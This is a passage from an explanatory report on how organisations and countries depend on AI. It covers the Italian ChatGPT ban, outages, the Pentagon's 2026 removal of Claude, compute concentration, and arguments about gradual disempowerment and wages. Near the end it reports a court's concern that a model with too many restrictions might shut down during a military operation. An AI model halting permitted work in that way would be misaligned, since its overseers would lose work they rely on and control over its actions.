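Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first results of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force. Using data on about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, they reported that Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure counts only releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. On an average day, 2.4 percent of users with a listed employer or other organisation released something, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points.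 The researchers found no significant effect on these users' other activity, or on any activity by users without a listed organisation.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days on each side of the ban. Instead of releases, it measured output more broadly, along with the share of proposed code changes that project owners accepted. It found no significant overall effect on either. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became about 8 percent more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements), but this result was only weakly significant.

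To explain why novices did better without help, Kreitmeir and Raschky point to ChatGPT's mistakes at the time. In one test of 517 programming questions, it got 52 percent wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky add that ChatGPT may simply have distracted people.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including four weeks after ChatGPT returned. They measured productivity by counting code changes, proposed changes and new projects. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. It fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users, who had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

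Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other team's short study period. This can't be the whole explanation, because their week-by-week estimates show the largest fall, about 8 percent, in the first week of the ban. The teams also counted different activities, chose different comparison countries and defined novices differently. Nobody has yet worked out which of these choices matters. The evidence that the ban hurt novices is somewhat stronger, because it covers more people over a longer time, but a result that changes sign with the method is a poor basis for policy.

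Neither team measured lost ability, because neither compared programmers with their own work before ChatGPT existed. Both also averaged over all Italian programmers, many of whom may never have used ChatGPT. If only a quarter had, a 6.4 percent fall overall would mean a fall of about 26 percent among users. Some users got round the ban, and Italian searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped within days. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, remained available, but Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in the programming languages it supported and those it did not. These effect sizes are now mainly of historical interest, because programmers today hand whole tasks to AI agents.

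### Stock trading during outages

Technical failures are useful to researchers because users can't prepare for them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied trading in American shares during eight major ChatGPT outages. The outages occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent relative to its average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. Volume fell only after about 30 minutes, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news and for those with more short-term institutional investors.

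*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) focuses on retail investors, people who trade on their own account, during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks in each five-minute interval with trading at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, retail trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and the number of retail trades fell by 6.3 percent.

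Markets were also calmer without ChatGPT. In He's data, volatility fell by 9 percent and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. Cheng and his co-authors also found smaller price swings, and took them as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. He's interpretation is different. When ChatGPT was working, retail investors' opinions were more alike, and prices that moved with their selling tended to reverse within days, as one would expect if many people had overreacted together. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* supports Cheng's interpretation, reporting that prices absorbed information more slowly while ChatGPT was down. In its model, both accounts can be true, because AI makes trading better informed at first but leads to more shared mistakes as more people adopt it.

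Many investors can now switch to a second AI service when one fails, which He notes would make her estimates too low. *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026), by Runjing Lu, Yongxin Xu and Luka Vulicevic, addresses this problem directly. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (2026), Lu, Xu and Vulicevic collected outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separated severe failures at one provider from failures at several. They then examined how share prices reacted to company news when an outage lasted past the market's close. An effect that appeared only when several providers failed would suggest technology dependence, while an effect from single failures would suggest supplier dependence.

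The trading studies show that investors use AI, but they are weak evidence that investors depend on it. About nine-tenths of trading continued during the outages, and an investor who waits two hours to buy a share usually loses little. An outage can even improve a market for other people, as He's results suggest, so a fall in activity is not always a loss to society.

### Workers who did not want to stop

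*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on heavy users of AI language models in South Korea who were asked to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Participants postponed tasks until the study was over, or gave them up. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Another, a private English teacher, rearranged her schedule or worked overtime because finding material took so long. Several disliked having to ask colleagues for help, although two found people more helpful than AI. Some also understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

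These accounts come from ten people, six of them students, whom the researchers chose because they relied on AI. The researchers did not measure their output. The diaries are more useful for showing what a short test can miss. One student said she would not have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

The same reluctance spoiled a much larger experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a follow-up with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

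METR (2026) reported in February that it could not rely on the results. More programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR's raw estimates were that AI now shortened tasks by 18 percent for returning programmers and 4 percent for new ones, but the data for both groups were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing tasks were the ones where people expected AI to help most.

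The refusals are good evidence that programmers preferred to work with AI, but they don't show that anyone had lost the ability to work without it. Programmers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they disliked the conditions. One participant avoided tasks that, by their own estimate, would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which implies that they could still do them unaided. That estimate may be wrong, since METR had earlier found programmers' judgements of their own speed unreliable. To measure any loss of ability, METR would have needed to compare the programmers' unaided work with similar work from before they used AI.

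Programmers' preference for working with AI still matters to an employer who is considering giving it up. If programmers would leave for a competitor that allows AI, the cost of replacing them is part of the one-off cost of switching, no matter how well they could have worked without it.

### Running the test in an organisation

An organisation can avoid several of these problems because it decides who does which work. The hypothetical benefits office might start with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, so that it can measure errors as well as speed. For $V_0$ it needs records from before it adopted AI, and these are only useful if the claims were about as difficult then. If it has no such records, it could test caseworkers in a neighbouring office that has not adopted AI. $V_0$ is easiest to measure before the office buys the system.

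The office then draws lots to decide which teams work without AI. The other teams keep it during the same weeks, so that a rush of new claims affects both groups. Managers hand out claims in the order they arrive, which prevents anyone from holding back the hard ones, and record every claim a team leaves unfinished. METR is considering similar changes for its future studies, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, better pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either with AI or without it throughout. Where mistakes could hurt somebody, a second caseworker should check decisions before they go out.

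Managers also have to make sure that employees who lose the AI don't use it elsewhere, including on their own phones. They could let another group use a rival AI service. If that group did as well as before, the office would have found that it depended on its supplier, a problem that a second contract could solve.

A small trial can easily miss a serious loss. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a researcher needs about 820 cases in each period. A benefits office that decides 50,000 claims a month can manage that, but a single clinic might need a year.

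The office should measure *W* more than once, because people may get better again with practice. Continuing the invented example:

| Claims per caseworker per day | First day | Week 4 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output without AI (*W*) | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| Lost ability ($V_0 - W$, with $V_0 = 20$) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Drop from working with AI ($V_1 - W$, with $V_1 = 50$) | 34 | 32 | 31 |

After twelve weeks the caseworkers have recovered nearly all of their old skill, but the office would still need about 2.6 caseworkers for every one it has now. A manager who worried only about deskilling would have missed this shortage. Repeating the exercise regularly also gives the office practice in working without AI.

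### Why a short outage can mislead

Postponed work can make an outage look better or worse than a lasting withdrawal. Suppose an office completes 100 tasks a day with AI and 70 without it. A four-day outage leaves 120 tasks undone. If staff complete 110 a day once the AI is back, they clear the backlog in twelve working days. A researcher would find a 30 percent loss of output during the outage but no loss over the whole month. In a lasting withdrawal, staff can't use AI to catch up, and the backlog reaches 1,800 tasks after 60 working days unless the office hires people or drops some of the work.

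Short outages can overstate the lasting loss because they come as a surprise. People lose time looking for workarounds, as Kreitmeir and Raschky originally suspected the Italian programmers did. With a few months' notice, an organisation can simplify its forms and decide which tasks were never worth doing. People who have become less attentive may also become more attentive again, if the Norwegian trial is a good guide.

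Brief periods without AI can understate reliance because people make efforts they could not keep up, such as working overtime for a week. Colleagues and suppliers who still have AI can also help out, which would not be possible if a whole country gave it up. Over a longer period, the employees who know the old method retire. The Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial introduced them to the software, so they had earlier skills to fall back on. Someone who has only done a job with AI would have to learn to do it without AI for the first time.

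## Changing supplier: what two cut-offs in 2026 showed

When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, programmers lost a chatbot that was four months old. By 2026 some organisations had built software and daily routines around one particular model, so if they lost it they also had to rebuild those. Two US government decisions that year cut customers off from Anthropic's models. In February the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using the company's Claude models. In June customers lost access to two Anthropic models with almost no warning and got it back 19 days later.

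### The order to remove Claude

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes and said existing rules already forbade those uses, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company. He allowed six months, until 27 August, for the removal of its products. The deadline then moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, which gave everyone until 29 September.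 Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that units could ask to keep Claude for longer in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", but only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to run on the military's classified networks. It mainly sorted and summarised intelligence reports, and American forces were using it in the war with Iran. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, the former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an agent working alone. It was not connected to any weapons.

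### From inventory to retraining

The Pentagon first had to find out where it was using Claude, but the April memo ordering this took a long time to reach the people who could answer. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May, seven weeks later. On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that had not began searching only after 98 of the 180 days had passed.

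The search was difficult because software companies build on each other's products. A contractor might buy a program for reading documents without knowing that it sends them to Claude. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, adds that military offices asked for different things by different dates, and that large contractors rewrote the requests before passing them on. One form was worded so badly that a company could arguably have ticked either box. Others covered the suppliers of a company's suppliers and included a reminder that false statements to the government are a crime. A careful company would take its time answering such requests.

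Finding another supplier was much quicker. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks within hours of Hegseth's declaration in February. Outside the Pentagon, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But putting a new model to use took longer than signing a contract. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to an alternative, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

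Installing a different model on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but reconnecting everything around it takes longer. Maven, the software company Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and automated workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Military developers also stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. Meanwhile, some staff went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

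The rebuilt systems then needed security approval. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Approval can't fully overlap with reconnection, because inspectors have to examine the system people will use.

Retraining came last. Staff had to learn the new model's typical mistakes as well as its menus. People who had used Claude for months knew which of its answers needed a second look, and Kahn was concerned that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. An office that only counted finished reports during the changeover would miss this problem, since the reports would arrive on time but contain more errors.

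### Users who waited for a settlement

Many users did not want to stop using Claude. Contractors and officials told Reuters that it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building things with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement before the deadline.

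This was a reasonable bet for some of them. Suppose that switching costs an office *S*, that missing the deadline would add a penalty *P*, and that the office puts the probability of a settlement at *q*. If it switches now, it pays *S*. If it waits, it pays nothing after a settlement and *S* + *P* otherwise. Waiting has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-q)(S+P) < S, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{P}{S+P}$$

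If switching costs $10 million and switching late adds another $5 million, an office should wait whenever it thinks a settlement is more than one-third likely. Each postponed deadline makes waiting more attractive, because it suggests that the penalty for being late is small.

The courts gave people further reason to wait. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. A California judge suspended one designation in March, and La República's *Jueza estadounidense bloquea la inclusión de Anthropic en la lista negra* (2026) reported another ruling against the blacklisting in late August. The other designation stayed in force throughout. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, four days before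 the last deadline. Contractors had been asking since March whether to move quickly to another provider or leave in a way that would let them come back.

### How long it took

Early estimates of the time needed ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mostly because people were describing different tasks:

| Who | Task | Early estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Installing another model | Minutes |
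| Cameron Stanley, Pentagon AI chief | Starting to move operations in Iran off Claude | More than a month |
| An IT contractor | Recertifying systems that ran on Claude | Possibly months |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certifying a new system in place of an old one | 12 to 18 months |
| Pete Hegseth | Removing Claude altogether | Six months |

On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He also said that Maven had moved months earlier and that the remaining work would move by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Finishing then would have met the third deadline and missed the first by about a month.

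Saunders's estimate therefore looks too long, at least for Maven. It may still be right for a normal approval, because the Pentagon could have hurried this one and accepted more risk to save time. Michael's figure also needs some caution, because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and gave a round number. His figure covered classified systems, not the contractors still filling in forms. The last tenth may also have been the hardest to move.

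Opinions differ on whether the military ended up worse off. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is partly unfair to the new models, because the government's general AI portal did not let this official build agents or connect the AI to email. Both accounts are anecdotal. If Michael is right, the lasting shortfall *D* in the exit-cost equation was zero or negative, and the Pentagon's main losses were the expense of switching and the work lost during the switch.

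Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The customer's exit cost doesn't include this loss, but a government might reasonably consider it when deciding whether to drop a large domestic supplier.

### The Pentagon kept using AI

The Pentagon ended its dependence on one supplier by moving the work to others. In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, and his remedy was to have several. The military kept using Palantir's software with different models inside it, so its reliance on Palantir did not change.

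Reliance on AI in general may have grown in the same months. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer hand in work without running it through AI at least once. The Pentagon's experience is therefore good evidence that a large organisation can change models in about seven months, even in wartime and with reluctant users, but not that it could manage without AI.

The staff who went back to Excel are the only example of that, and a partial one, because they were waiting for another model. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. To keep up that pace without AI, the military would need far more analysts, and training them would take years. It could instead choose fewer targets, which would require no recruitment but would mean fighting the war differently.

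The Pentagon also had an advantage that most customers lack, because it had set the deadline itself. When the work ran late, it could move the date and keep using Claude, which a customer can't do if its supplier disappears.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic suspended both for everyone, including Americans, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

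To serve only Americans, a provider has to know the nationality of everyone who uses a model, including each employee of a corporate customer. It can't learn that from an ordinary business account. This is probably why an order aimed at foreigners also cut off domestic customers.

The order applied to two models, so customers could still use a less capable one from Anthropic or go to a competitor. How much they lost would depend on how closely they had built their work around the missing models. The hypothetical benefits office shows the difference that preparation makes. Each month without AI leaves it with 40,000 undecided claims. Suppose it loses its model overnight and has to move to another supplier, using invented times for the same tasks that the Pentagon faced. The office can draw up its inventory while it negotiates a contract, but the later tasks follow one another:

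$$T = \max(\text{inventory}, \text{contract}) + \text{reconnection} + \text{approval} + \text{retraining}$$

| Weeks needed | Unprepared | Second supplier already approved |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 4 | 0 |
| Contract | 6 | 0 |
| Reconnection | 8 | 1 |
| Approval | 12 | 0 |
| Retraining | 3 | 2 |
| Total (*T*) | 29 | 3 |
| Claims undecided by then | about 271,000 | 28,000 |

Speeding up the inventory would not help the unprepared office, because the contract takes longer. Approving a second supplier in advance would save the most time.

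In a 19-day cut-off, however, both offices would end up with about 25,000 undecided claims. The prepared office would get its old model back two days before it had finished switching, and the unprepared one would still be drawing up its inventory. For a cut-off this short, the number of caseworkers matters more than the number of suppliers. But nobody would know on the first day how long the cut-off would last. The unprepared office would have to choose between starting an expensive move that might be unnecessary and waiting for a model that might never come back.

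### Countries that rely on foreign AI

When the Pentagon dropped one American supplier, it had several others to choose from. A ministry in another country can sign with the same companies, but this protects it less because the US government can give orders to all of them. Lawfare reports that around the time of the June suspension, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A ministry with contracts at both companies would have some protection if one went bankrupt or raised its prices, but much less if the US government restricted exports.

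There are few alternatives because most AI computing power is in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the total, so the shares are approximate. They are also based on where the machines are rather than who owns them, and the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity keep some of it abroad. German authorities can inspect a data centre in Frankfurt, but an American owner must also obey American export controls.

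China has gone a long way towards supplying itself but is still far behind. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7 percent of the American one's computing capacity. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the two countries, since a country might spread its chips over many smaller centres. But it suggests that money and electricity are not enough without a supply of advanced chips.

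The European Union has chosen to build data centres first. In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025), the European Commission aimed to at least triple the Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and planned to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The €20 billion is roughly half of what OpenAI alone has committed to computing for 2026. Europe would have to import most of the chips, because Nvidia designs the leading ones in the United States and manufacturers in Asia make them.

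A data centre full of imported chips gives some protection against a sudden cut-off, although critics can fairly object that it only moves the dependence from the model provider to the chip supplier. A foreign provider can switch off a model within a day, but if a foreign government stops exporting chips, the ones already installed keep running until they wear out.

Suppose a country's chips last *N* years and it replaces an equal share of them each year. If imports stop, the share still working after *t* years is 1 − *t*/*N*. If the country needs a share *e* of its capacity for essential services, it can keep those going for

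$$t = N(1-e)$$

If chips last five years and essential services take up 30 percent of capacity, the country has three and a half years to find another source. That is more than the two years the hypothetical benefits office needs to recruit and train its caseworkers. The country would have less time if demand grew, or if the foreign maker withheld software updates that the chips needed. It would also need a model it could run on its own machines, such as an open-weight model.

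Whether national capacity is worth its cost depends on how often cut-offs would happen and how much harm they would do. Suppose, using invented figures, that domestic capacity costs €300 million a year more than renting the same service from abroad. If it would prevent €6 billion of damage in a long cut-off, it is worth the extra cost once the yearly probability of one exceeds 5 percent. If the likely event is more like June's, with other models still available and damage of perhaps €200 million, cut-offs would have to happen more than three times every two years. The June suspension alone is therefore a weak argument for a very large building programme. The case is stronger for a smaller reserve that covers payments, hospitals and benefits, where a long interruption would do the most harm.

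A government can also fall out with a domestic supplier, as the Pentagon did. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon as saying that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The appeals court sided with the Pentagon partly because it accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. A country with a single national AI company could have the same dispute and would have no other domestic supplier. The United States could replace Anthropic within months because it had at least three other developers able to do the work, and few countries could afford to support that many.

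## Work, wages and people's bargaining power

When Anthropic tried to set conditions on how the Pentagon used its models, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Similarly, an employer has to take workers' conditions seriously if replacing them would be slow or expensive, but much less so if a substitute is ready. No employer or government has ever had a substitute for most of the workforce. If AI became one, people could lose influence over companies and governments even if they kept their pay and legal rights.

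### Where the influence comes from

A strike puts pressure on an employer by stopping work that nobody else can do. Suppose caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office handle all 50,000 claims a month. If they strike, every claim is late. If AI decides 40,000 of the claims on its own, the same strike delays only 10,000. The caseworkers still have the right to strike, but striking gives them less bargaining power.

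Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to be more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, which limits what even a dictator can do.

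Being needed for their work gives people influence only if they are free to refuse it, and usually only if they can refuse together. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people, but used force to stop them from withholding it.

### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this source of influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument covers culture as well, but the steps are clearest for the economy and the state:

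| Step | Economy | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system serves people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees it | Firms mostly make what consumers want | Governments provide schools, courts and services |
| 2. People steer it on purpose, and also because it needs them | They strike and boycott. They also earn wages and choose what to buy | They vote and protest. They also pay taxes and staff the army and the ministries |
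| 3. Competition rewards replacing people with AI | Firms that insist on human oversight lose to faster rivals | Countries that rely on human soldiers and officials fall behind |
| 4. People lose influence | With less income, they have less effect on what firms make | Governments lose less by ignoring them |
| 5. Each loss makes the other worse | Companies spend their profits on shaping policy | Governments that support people out of AI revenue gain power over them |
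| 6. People can no longer command resources or change outcomes | Markets might stop supplying some necessities | Elections continue but decide little |

According to the paper, AI also makes existing bad incentives more dangerous because it would follow them more effectively than people do. People may at first remain comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

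The fifth step, the most original part of the argument, concerns the obvious remedy for lost wages, which is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would protect people from the market but make them more vulnerable to the state, because they would depend on its payments and it would no longer depend on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues support most of these steps with historical examples and reasoning about incentives, not measurements. The second step needs the most support, because the rest of the argument assumes that governments and firms serve people mainly because they need them. If laws, votes and habits matter more than need, replacing workers would do much less political harm.

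### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. A ruler who sells oil can pay soldiers and officials without taxing the population, and so gains little by educating it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI with such a resource. They expect profits from AI to affect governments and companies in the same way, but more strongly, because AI does not run out and could also replace the workers an oil state still needs, such as those in its ports and police stations.

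Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these states rely on oil, they would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

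Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that hundreds of books and articles link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. The claim is that these outcomes are more likely in oil-rich countries, and there are important exceptions.

Oil is also an imperfect comparison because an oil field can earn money for decades, while rivals soon overtake even the best AI models. Competition may therefore leave AI developers with little profit to tax or to spend on influence. But the owners of chips and data centres could still collect most of the income. An economic model of full automation predicts this outcome even in perfectly competitive markets.

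### How pay could hold up while labour's share collapses

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages under artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. People and computers can then both contribute to any task:

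$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here *X* is the amount of the task done, *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power needed to match one worker. If α is infinite, no computer can do the task.

The model separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Bottleneck work probably includes producing energy, and supplementary work probably includes live performance. As computing power increases, the economy automates every bottleneck, because relying on a fixed number of people would limit growth. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves and do some bottleneck work alongside machines.

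An employer will not pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. Restrepo finds that the wage of someone who competes with AI settles at

$$w = A\,c$$

where *A* is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. The other term, *c*, is the computing power needed to replace the worker at whichever of their tasks takes the most. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, or automating their work would pay.

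If all work is a bottleneck and all *H* workers have the same skills, total output *Y* and the labour share, meaning the part of national income paid for work, are

$$Y = A\,(Q + cH) \qquad \text{labour share} = \frac{cH}{Q + cH}$$

with *Q* now standing for all the computing power in the economy. Suppose there are a million workers, replacing each one takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit produces €4,000 of output a year. Every worker then earns €40,000.

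| Computing power, million units | Output, € billion | Wage, € | Total wages, € billion | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 40,000 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 440 | 40,000 | 40 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4,040 | 40,000 | 40 | 1% |

Nobody's pay changes from the first row to the last, but the economy becomes about 50 times larger and nearly all the growth goes to the owners of computing power. Workers' bargaining power also collapses. In these rows people and computers add to output separately, so a general strike would cut output by exactly the labour share, which is half in the first row and 1 percent in the last. In today's economy production needs both people and machines, so a general strike stops almost everything. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed".

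The model gives no date for this, but its sources can be used to estimate roughly how far off it is. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, equal to between 10,000 and a million brains. Capacity would have to double another 13 to 20 times to match eight billion people. This probably overstates the growth needed, because a computer often needs far less computing power than a brain to do the same task, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

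### What the result assumes

Restrepo's conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- Given enough computing power, machines can do any work, including physical work and jobs such as therapy.
- Computing power keeps growing without limit.
- Labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, and doubling both doubles output.
- Competitive markets pay workers what they add to output.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* relaxes the first assumption. Perception and movement come easily to people but can take enormous amounts of computing power to automate. If physical tasks require enough computing power, people keep doing them for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income even as the economy grows.

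Wages may also do worse than Restrepo predicts. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) models an economy with both traditional capital, such as buildings, and machines that can replace workers. As these machines accumulate, each worker adds less to output and wages decline. The paper's solution is to give workers a small part of the rapidly growing output. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stop growing and the labour share falls to zero if automation is fast enough relative to capital accumulation. If automation is slower, wages keep growing and labour keeps a share of income.

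Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they would have been without AI, because some of them could always form a zone without AGI and produce as before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that the useful comparison is with today's economy, which has already automated part of its work. They cite evidence that wages fall when automation takes over the tasks that require most expertise. They add that scarce minerals could limit growth, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they add to output. This last objection is the most serious here, because it means workers would lose political influence before their wages fell rather than after.

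Even in Restrepo's model, some people do badly during the transition. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, workers move gradually to other tasks and total wages rise throughout. If a lack of technical knowledge holds it back, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how, and pay can drop suddenly. Workers lose the premium they earned for being scarce when firms automate the last task that only they could do.

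### Pay and employment by late 2026

The US labour share was the lowest on record in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On another measure, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

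AI can't have caused most of this decline. The labour share in business outside farming was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Most of that fall came before anyone had used a chatbot at work. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001 in a speech described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The labour share can also fall without anyone losing work, for example when chip makers' profits rise sharply. The decline does undermine a premise of Kulveit and colleagues, who wrote that the share had stayed at around 60 percent for over a century.

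The latest employment figures are harder to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add over 90,000, but unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, but the labour force shrank by a million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the number of people in work barely changed. Economists pointed to an ageing workforce and lower immigration. One called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one.

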